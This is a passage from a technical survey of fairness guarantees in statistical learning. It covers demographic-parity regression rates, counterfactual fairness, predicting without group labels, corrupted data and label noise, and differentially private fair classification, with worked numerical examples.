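Fukuchi and Sakuma's fairness requirement is weaker than Chzhen and Schreuder's. They measure unfairness by the largest Wasserstein-2 distance between two groups' predictions. For a large enough sample size n, this distance must be at most a constant times n^(−c), for some c up to 1/2, with probability at least 1 − δ. They argue that requiring exact fairness on an unknown population would allow only constant predictors. But because the constant multiplying n^(−c) can be any number, their requirement sets no definite limit on unfairness at a given sample size.

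### Ordinary regression plus a one-dimensional correction

Both minimax analyses of linear models assume a specific formula for the outcome. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* instead proves a meta-theorem that converts known minimax rates for ordinary regression into rates for fair regression.

The theorem uses transport maps, the functions that turn each group's ordinary predictions into fair ones. Let E(n) be the minimax squared error of ordinary regression with n examples from one group, and let E_fair(n) be the minimax squared distance from the fair optimum. With group weights wₛ and nₛ examples from group s,

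E(n) ≤ E_fair(n) ≤ C [ L² Σ wₛ E(nₛ) + (ñ/ln ñ)^(−a/(a+b)) ],

where ñ is the smallest value of nₛ/wₛ, which equals n if the sample matches the weights. L limits the slope of the transport maps.

The exponents a and b describe how hard these maps are to learn. They come from approximating the true map with larger and larger families of simple maps. At step j, the squared distance between the true map and the best map in the family is of order 2^(−aj), and the logarithm of the number of distinguishable maps in the family grows like 2^(bj). Maps are easy to learn if a is large and b is small.

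The lower bound holds because f* is already fair when the groups are identical. For the upper bound, the algorithm fits an ordinary regressor on half of the sample and estimates the transport maps on the other half. An error of e in the ordinary prediction becomes at most Le after the correction, which explains the factor L². The algorithm estimates all the maps together, requiring that at every fair value z, the weighted average of the groups' original predictions is z, as with the $48,000 fair salary in the earlier example. Enforcing this condition exactly can be computationally hard, and the theory does not yet cover methods that enforce it approximately.

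A transport map is a function of one number, the ordinary prediction, while f* usually depends on many features. Learning the map is therefore often the easier task. If the maps have m derivatives, then a = 2m and b = 1, and the error from the maps is of order n^(−2m/(2m+1)), apart from logarithms. For regression, the paper's example is a function built in stages, in which no stage combines more than k variables at a time. With smoothness r at the stage that is hardest to learn, the ordinary error is of order n^(−2r/(2r+k)). (The printed exponent lacks the factor of 2 in the numerator, which is standard for squared error.)

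Suppose a salary model combines three features into a score for experience, two others into a score for qualifications, and the two scores into a salary. No stage uses more than three variables, so k = 3. If the stages and the maps all have smoothness 1, the regression error is of order n^(−2/5) and the map error of order n^(−2/3). At n = 10,000, these are about 0.025 and 0.002 if we ignore constants and logarithms. The regression error dominates, so fair regression has the same rate as ordinary regression.

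The theorem leaves the exact rate open in the opposite case. If ordinary regression had an error of order 1/n but the maps had only one derivative, the lower bound would be of order 1/n and the upper bound of order n^(−2/3). The worked example gives an exact rate even for such cases, but the theorem's lower bound includes only the regression error.

The meta-theorem also has several premises:

- Outcomes are bounded, and f* has a density in every group.
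- The slopes of the transport maps lie between 1/L and L, so the correction cannot tear similar predictions apart or merge different ones.
- The predictions in each group satisfy a Poincaré-type inequality, which rules out separate clusters with a gap between them.
- The family of populations allows every combination of its outcome distributions and feature distributions, and any exchange of distributions between groups. The learner therefore cannot exploit knowledge about how the groups differ.
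- The possible regression functions form a convex set, so any average of two of them is also possible.

The theorem requires a method to be fair only in the limit, so a method that returned the ordinary predictor for samples of fewer than a million people and a fair one for larger samples would qualify. The algorithm in the proof does better, since its unfairness is at most a constant times the error in the estimated maps. But an employer with 10,000 records who had to keep unfairness under a cap would need a safety margin like the one in Chzhen and Schreuder's linear estimator, and the theorem does not account for the extra data such a margin would require.

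### Parity at every level of ability

Fairness clearly increases the amount of data needed in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. Its running example is a model that predicts students' grades. Each student has a hidden ability V between 0 and 1, which has the same distribution in every group. Ability and group together influence the observed features, such as homework marks, and the features influence the grade. A prediction is counterfactually fair if its distribution would be the same had the student belonged to another group. Under this causal model, this is equivalent to demographic parity among students at each value of V.

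The estimator requires V to be calculable from a student's features and group. It divides the range of V into equal intervals and applies the barycentre correction within each. With 8,000 students and 20 intervals, each interval contains about 400 students. Mixing students of different abilities within an interval adds an error proportional to its width, here 1/20 = 0.05. Sampling adds an error of order √(20/8,000) = 0.05, which grows as the intervals narrow and contain fewer students. With n students, the best number of intervals grows like n^(1/3), and both errors then shrink like n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors.

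The same rate applies to the unfairness, which is the groups' squared Wasserstein-2 spread averaged over V, and to the squared distance from the ideal correction of the same regressor. The published bound on the increase in risk over that ideal correction is only of order n^(−1/6), unless the ideal correction has zero risk. The constants are also large. For two groups with predictions between −1 and 1, and distributions that change with V at a rate of at most 1, unfairness cannot exceed 1, but the bound on it does for samples below about 2.6 million, so it gives no information at those sizes.

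The method did much better than this in an experiment on the first-year grades of Black and White law students, from a data set of over 21,000. With V inferred from a causal model, the correction reduced unfairness at equal ability to 0.9% of its original level and raised the root-mean-square error by 5.4%. The ordinary barycentre method, which ignores V, left 8.8% of the unfairness with almost the same error. When a neural network inferred V instead, the new method left 20% of the unfairness. The guarantees assume V is known, so they do not cover errors in inferring it.

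A matching lower bound shows that no estimator can achieve a squared distance from the fair optimum of smaller order than n^(−1/3) on all populations of this kind. The bound holds even when the statistician knows the exact value of f* for every student in the sample, so all of the error in that case comes from learning the fair correction.

In the hard populations, every prediction is either low, between −1 and −1/2, or high, between 1/2 and 1. In one group, half of the predictions are high at every ability. In the other, the share of high predictions is slightly above one half in some intervals of V and slightly below in others. With 20 intervals and a rate of change of at most 1, the share can differ from one half by at most 0.025. An interval contains about 200 students from this group, so the measured share has a standard error of 0.035, which is too large to tell reliably whether the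 true share is above or below one half.

Getting this share wrong by h puts a fraction of students proportional to h on the wrong side of a gap in the predictions. Their predictions are off by a fixed amount, so the squared error is proportional to h, which is of order n^(−1/3). Without the gap, the same mistake would shift many predictions by an amount of order h, and the squared error would be of order h², or n^(−2/3).

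The premises therefore differ from those of the meta-theorem in two ways, and each slows learning. The table gives the approximate order of the squared error when f* is known. Only the entry for parity at every ability with a gap is a proved lower bound. The other three come from the same rough calculation.

| Parity required | Predictions without a gap | Predictions with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | n^(−1) | n^(−1/2) |
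| At every ability | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1/3) |

The two results are compatible because the meta-theorem requires only overall parity and assumes there are no gaps. In the hard populations, the correction moves some low predictions to the middle but leaves nearly identical ones low, so its slope has no limit. The Poincaré-type inequality also fails.

A corollary restates the lower bound in terms of risk. It compares an estimator with the most accurate predictor whose unfairness is at most a small constant times (ln n/n)^(1/3). On some population, the estimator's excess risk over this predictor is at least of order n^(−1/3). The corollary is stated for every estimator, but its proof applies only to estimators that stay within the same unfairness limit with high probability. Without this restriction the statement would be false, because an accurate but unfair predictor has negative excess risk.

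A school could reduce the extra data it needs by requiring parity only within a fixed number of ability bands, say five. The number of comparisons then stops growing with the sample, and the rates in the first row of the table apply, with about a fifth of the students in each band. But students of different ability within a band may still be treated unequally, and more data will not fix this.

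## Guarantees when group labels are missing, data are corrupted or privacy is required

Group-specific cut-offs and the fair salary formula both need each new person's group label S. Employers often don't have it, and in some places the law forbids them to use it. The exponentiated-gradient reduction needs S only in training, but its guarantee compares the result with the best fair rule in a chosen class and doesn't cover what that rule does to individuals.

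### Predicting without the group label

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, derived the form of the best predictor under demographic parity for two groups and squared error, when predictions may depend only on the features. It uses two numbers for each person. One is the regression function without S, f*(x) = E[Y | X = x]. The other is proportional to

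Δ(x) = P(S = 1 | X = x)/p₁ − P(S = 0 | X = x)/p₀,

where p₁ and p₀ are the groups' population shares. Δ is positive if people with features x are more common in group 1 than in group 0.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women have features of three types, and that market salaries depend only on the type.

| Features | Men | Women | Market salary | Best fair salary without S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more common among men | 60 | 20 | $50,000 | $45,000 |
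| equally common | 20 | 20 | $42,000 | $42,000 |
| more common among women | 20 | 60 | $40,000 | $45,000 |

The middle type contains as many men as women, so its salary has no effect on parity and stays at the market level. The first type has 40 more men than women and the last has 40 more women than men, so parity requires them to have the same salary. The two types are equally large, so paying both the midpoint of their market salaries changes salaries least. In general, the predictor pairs people who have positive Δ with people who have negative Δ, and predictions change most for those whose features are most typical of one group.

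The result treats similar people differently. A woman with a market salary of $40,000 ends up ahead of a woman with $42,000, and the reason may be a feature unrelated to the job, such as a hobby more common among women. The constraint was meant to help women, but the 20 women of the first type lose $5,000 each, and 20 men gain $5,000. Divol and Gaucher call this indirect disparate treatment, because the predictor doesn't use S directly but relies on an estimate of it. Their theorem explains a pattern other researchers had already found in simulations.

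Divol and Gaucher prove that no predictor without access to S can satisfy parity and strictly preserve the order of f* within both groups, unless f* already satisfies parity. They assume that people with any given features may belong to either group. If a fair predictor did preserve the order, f* would be an increasing function of the prediction within each group. The same features occur in both groups, so the function would be the same in both. Parity gives the predictions the same distribution in both groups, so f* would have the same distribution in both groups as well. Strict order also rules out ties, so predicting the same salary for everyone counts as a violation even though it reverses no one's order.

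Ignoring S also reduces accuracy. In the example, the average squared change in salary is 20 million. The barycentre formula, which uses S, lowers this to 8.4 million if it breaks ties at random, and it never reverses the order of two people of the same sex.

When S is available, a bank can compute one fair score and get the best fair yes-or-no decisions from it at any cut-off. Without S, this works only if the decisions are nested, meaning that anyone the bank refuses under a lenient standard is also refused under a stricter one. The best fair rule at standard y approves an applicant when η(x) ≥ y + κΔ(x), where κ depends on y. Take an applicant with η = 0.42 and Δ = −1. If κ is 0.05 at y = 0.5 and 0.2 at y = 0.6, the applicant's cut-off falls from 0.45 to 0.40, so the bank refuses them under the lenient standard but approves them under the stricter one, and no single score can reproduce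 both decisions.

### How well the group must be predicted

Divol and Gaucher describe the best predictor but do not estimate it from data. The unlabelled post-processing method of Chzhen and colleagues estimates it for any number of groups. It draws each person's score at random from a grid, using estimates of f* and of the group probabilities P(S = s | X = x). If both functions are known, the unfairness with data from T unlabelled people is within order σ/√T of the caps, up to logarithmic factors, where σ² = Σ (1 − pₛ)/pₛ and pₛ is group s's share of the population. σ is about 1.4 for two equal groups and about 10 for groups with shares of 99% and 1%.

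With estimated group probabilities, the bound has a second term that more unlabelled data does not reduce. The method divides each group probability by the group's share, which also enlarges any error in that probability. If the estimated probabilities have a root-mean-square error of 0.05, the second term is 0.14 for two equal groups, 0.26 for shares of 80% and 20%, and 1.0 for shares of 95% and 5%. The term is zero when the probabilities are exactly right, even if the group is hard to predict. If the features reveal nothing about S, the correct probability is the same for everyone, and every predictor based on those features is already fair.

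The unfairness measure in this theorem compares the share of a group that receives each score with the overall share, so it can miss small differences that add up across neighbouring scores. With T = 10,000, the theorem uses a grid of 201 scores, and Chzhen and colleagues note that capping these differences at about 1/√T = 0.01 preserves the rate. If two groups are equal in size, with all men spread evenly over the top 100 scores and all women over the bottom 100, each group's share differs from the overall share by only 0.005 at every score. The caps are therefore met even though the groups are completely separated, so a user who plans to apply a cut-off should measure approval rates directly.

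### Corrupted records

All these bounds assume that the sample comes from the population of interest. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, ask what remains possible if some of the records are wrong in the worst possible way. Their model works as follows:

1. Nature draws a clean sample from the population.
2. A coin toss marks each record, independently, with probability q.
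3. An adversary, who knows the population, the clean sample and the learning algorithm, replaces the marked records with anything at all.
4. The algorithm sees only the resulting sample, but its risk and unfairness are measured on the clean population.

A guarantee that holds against every adversary also covers any survey error or historical bias that affects records in this pattern.

For demographic parity, let P₀ be the smaller group's share and P₁ the larger group's. Konstantinov and Lampert construct a class of rules on which every learning algorithm fails for some population and adversary. With probability at least 1/2, its risk and its disparity then exceed those of a better rule in the class by at least

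min{ q/(1 − q), 2P₀P₁ } and min{ q/(2P₀P₁(1 − q)), 1 }.

This bound does not depend on the sample size. In a second construction, the algorithm returns a rule with the lowest possible risk in the class, but its excess disparity is still at least min{ q/(2P₀), 1 }. The table gives the two bounds on excess disparity when 1% of records are corrupt.

| Smaller group's share | Excess disparity | Excess disparity with no loss of accuracy |
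|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.056 | 0.050 |
| 2% | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 1 |

The last column is more worrying in practice, because a bank that monitors only accuracy would notice nothing.

The proof of the first bound uses two populations that look the same after corruption. Out of every 1,000 applicants, 895 are members of the majority who would repay and 95 are members of the minority who would default. The other ten have rare features, five of type A and five of type B. In one population, type A are minority members who would repay and type B are majority members who would default. In the other, the two types are swapped. The bank has to choose between two rules that differ only in whether they approve type A or type B.

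The adversary controls about ten records in every thousand and uses them to insert applicants of types A and B with the group and label reversed. Type A then appears equally often as a good payer from the minority and as a defaulter from the majority, whichever population is the true one. More data does not break this tie, so the bank can do no better than guess. A wrong guess misclassifies ten applicants in a thousand. Five minority applicants lose approval, which lowers the minority's approval rate from 5% to zero, and five majority applicants gain it, which raises the majority's rate from 99.4% to 100%. The minority's rate changes more because the group is smaller.

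This population is artificial, and even its better rule has a disparity of 0.94. The theorem shows that no algorithm can be safe for every class of rules. It doesn't show that 1% of bad records would do this much damage to a real lender. If the class contains a constant rule, an algorithm can always return it and be perfectly fair. But Konstantinov and Lampert cite experiments by other researchers in which deliberately poisoned data made standard fair learners considerably less fair.

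For equal opportunity, the excess gap depends on the share of applicants who are good payers from the smaller group, instead of the group's total share. If those good payers make up 4% of applicants, corrupting 1% of the records can force an excess gap of 0.13.

No algorithm could improve much on these figures in the worst case. Konstantinov and Lampert prove that, for any class with finite VC dimension, minimising the measured error plus a multiple of the measured disparity on the corrupt data comes within a constant factor of the lower bound in large samples. Cleaner data does help. By the first bound, a bank whose smaller group makes up 10% of applicants can keep the excess disparity below 0.02 against every adversary only if fewer than about 0.36% of its records are corrupt.

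### Wrong group labels

Stronger guarantees are possible if only S is wrong and the mistakes are random. Suppose 10% of the people recorded as women are men, 5% of those recorded as men are women, and the mistakes are unrelated to features and outcomes. If a rule approves 50% of men and 30% of women, the recorded approval rates will be 49% and 32%. The recorded gap is 17 points instead of 20, or 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 85% of the true gap, and this ratio is the same for every rule. To keep the true gap below 5 points, the bank can cap the recorded gap at 4.25 points. It needs to know the two error rates, and its sampling error grows by about 18%, but more data still shrinks that error toward zero.

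Konstantinov and Lampert cite several methods from 2019 to 2021 that recover a fair model from wrong or even adversarially altered group labels. These methods explicitly assume that the features and outcomes are correct. The simple correction also assumes that the labeling mistakes are unrelated to the decisions. Suppose a rule approves half of 900 men and half of 100 women, but the records list ten of the approved women as men. The recorded approval rates are 50.5% for men and 44.4% for women. Mistakes in 1% of the records make a fair rule look unfair by six percentage points, and a larger sample with the same pattern of mistakes would show the same gap.

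### Why privacy noise hurts small groups

An algorithm is differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor e^φ, apart from a tiny probability δ′. A smaller φ (usually written ε) means stronger privacy. Algorithms achieve this by adding enough random noise to hide any one person's effect. One person can change the approval rate by about 0.0001 in a group of 9,000 but by 0.01 in a group of 100, so the smaller group's rate needs far more noise.

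In Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, the noise in the measured gap between approval rates has standard deviation

2√(2 ln(1.25/δ′)) / (φ × size of the smaller group).

With φ = 1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, this is 9.7 divided by the group's size, so adding men to the sample does not change the value for women. For 100 women it is 0.097, twice the ordinary sampling error of 0.046 at an approval rate of 30%. For 10,000 women it is 0.001, about a fifth of the sampling error. The two are equal at about 450 women, or 45,000 if φ is 0.1.

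Exact fairness is generally impossible under differential privacy. When δ′ is zero, any rule that the algorithm might return for one sample must also be possible for every other sample of the same size, because one sample can be turned into the other by changing one record at a time. An algorithm that must always be exactly fair on its sample can therefore return only rules that are fair on all samples of that size, such as constant rules.

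### Private cut-offs

The cheapest way to combine privacy and fairness is to keep the part of the algorithm that enforces fairness very small. Xue and Yu estimate η privately on half of the data and then look for the group-specific cut-offs on the other half. As the bank moves the cut-offs apart, the measured disparity falls steadily. The algorithm draws one random number, shifts this whole curve up or down by it, and uses the point where the shifted curve meets the cap. With N records, the disparity then exceeds the cap by at most an order of

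1/√N + 1/(Nφ),

apart from logarithms. With N = 10,000 the terms are 0.01 and 0.0001 for φ = 1, so privacy costs almost nothing. They become equal only at φ = 0.01. The theorem assumes that neither group's share falls below a fixed level, and the constants hide the dependence on that level.

Xue and Yu also cover federated learning, in which several servers, such as hospitals, each hold some of the records and share only privatised summaries. Shifting the curve once is no longer enough in this setting. Each hospital would have to report its disparity at many possible cut-offs, and every report uses up some of the privacy budget. Xue and Yu therefore have each hospital count its patients' scores in a binary tree of intervals. Each patient affects only one count at each level of the tree, so the total noise grows slowly with the number of cut-offs.

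If S equally large servers hold N records in total, the privacy term for the cut-offs becomes √S/(Nφ). For 10,000 patients in 100 hospitals, this term is ten times as large as it would be on a single server. Unlike the single-server bound, the federated fairness bound also includes the error in the estimate of η. Privacy noise adds a term √S/(Nφhᵈ) to that error, where d is the number of features and h is the width of the neighbourhoods the estimator averages over. With ten features scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and h = 0.5, this term is about 0.1/φ for one server and 1/φ for 100 hospitals, so the bound is uninformative at that size.

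The bound on fairness-aware excess risk separates four sources of error: ordinary classification, making the classifier private, estimating the fair cut-offs, and making those cut-offs private. With or without privacy, the error from the cut-offs vanishes if the best unconstrained rule already meets the cap on unfairness.

*Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) handles outcomes with many classes, assuming two groups and a known S. The method adds noise to the estimated group shares and to each step of the search for the multipliers that adjust the class probabilities. The expected unfairness exceeds the target by at most a constant times ln N/√N, compared with 1/√N for the best methods without privacy. The extra factor, ln N, is 9.2 when N is 10,000 unlabelled people. The constant depends on the smaller group's share but, as in the non-private method of Denis and colleagues,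 not on the quality of the estimated class probabilities.

The theorem behind this rate requires N² steps, or about 95 million for the 9,800 unlabelled people in Say and colleagues' experiment on the Adult data. They ran 100 steps, each far larger than the theorem allows. Even so, at φ = 0.5 and φ = 1, the method made fewer errors than earlier private methods at a similar or lower disparity, and its results were close to those of the same method without noise.

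### Private training

Making the whole training process private requires more data. Alabi (2019), in *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization*, studies a reduction in which every call to the learner is private. Each call uses part of the privacy budget, and the number of calls grows as K⁴/t², where K is the number of group statistics, such as false positive rates, and t is the permitted error. For a class with VC dimension d, the method needs a sample of order K⁴d/(φt³), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error therefore requires about eight times as much data, and doubling the number of statistics requires about sixteen times as much.

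An alternative method draws a single rule at random, favouring rules with a low combined error and unfairness. It needs only Kd/(φt²) examples, but it is not guaranteed to run in reasonable time unless the problem is convex. Alabi's lower bounds are smaller, at K/(φt) when δ′ is zero and √K/(φt) otherwise. The gap arises because both methods merge the error and the constraint into one objective and give the constraint a weight of order √K/t, which also magnifies the effect of the noise.

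Alabi compares the repeated-call method with an earlier private version of the exponentiated-gradient algorithm by Jagielski and colleagues, whose bound worsens as the rarest combination of group and outcome shrinks. At t = 0.1, a fall in that combination's share from 10% to 3% multiplies the required sample by ten. Alabi's bound does not mention group size, but some of the dependence on it is hidden in a constant. This constant limits how fast the constraint can change with losses averaged over the whole sample. If a group has 1% of the records, a change of 1 in its error rate changes that average by only 0.01, so the constant must be large for small groups. The bounds also apply only to the training sample, and the main aim is to protect S rather than the whole record.

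*Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Menart and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that protects the whole record and can train neural networks. At every step, the algorithm counts the predictions for each group in a small batch, adds noise to the counts, and uses them to update both the multipliers and the model. It also limits each person's influence on the model by clipping, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a set length.

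Their theorem covers a version without clipping. It bounds the distance from a stationary point, where small changes to the model no longer improve the penalised objective. Apart from logarithms and constants, the bound is

(√d/(nφ))^(1/3) + (1/(nφ))^(1/4),

where n is the size of the smallest group and d is now the number of model parameters. The second term is 0.10 for a group of 10,000 at φ = 1 and 0.32 for a group of 100. For a network with 6.4 million parameters, like the one in their experiments, the first term falls below 0.1 only when nφ exceeds 2.5 million.

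| Method | Error term that privacy adds or enlarges | Data needed to halve it | What the bound limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and Yu, one server | 1/(Nφ) | 2 times | disparity in the population |
| Say and colleagues | ln N/√N instead of 1/√N | about 5.6 times, starting from N = 10,000 | expected unfairness in the population |
| Alabi, repeated private calls | (K⁴d/(φn))^(1/3) | 8 times | error and unfairness on the training sample |
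| Yaghini and colleagues | (1/(nφ))^(1/4), n being the smallest group | 16 times | distance from a stationary point |

Privacy seems to harm the first two methods less, partly because their fairness bounds leave out the effect of estimating η or the class probabilities privately, which lowers accuracy instead. The last bound also seems very pessimistic. With φ = 1, the network of Yaghini and colleagues reached 90% accuracy on CelebA photographs with a parity gap of 10%, compared with 95% accuracy without privacy. On several tabular data sets, private logistic regression sometimes nearly matched the accuracy of the ordinary version.

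Even without noise, clipping lengths below 12.5 prevented the algorithm from achieving a required false negative rate of zero on the Adult data. A longer clipping length lets each person influence the model more, so the algorithm must add more noise to hide that influence.
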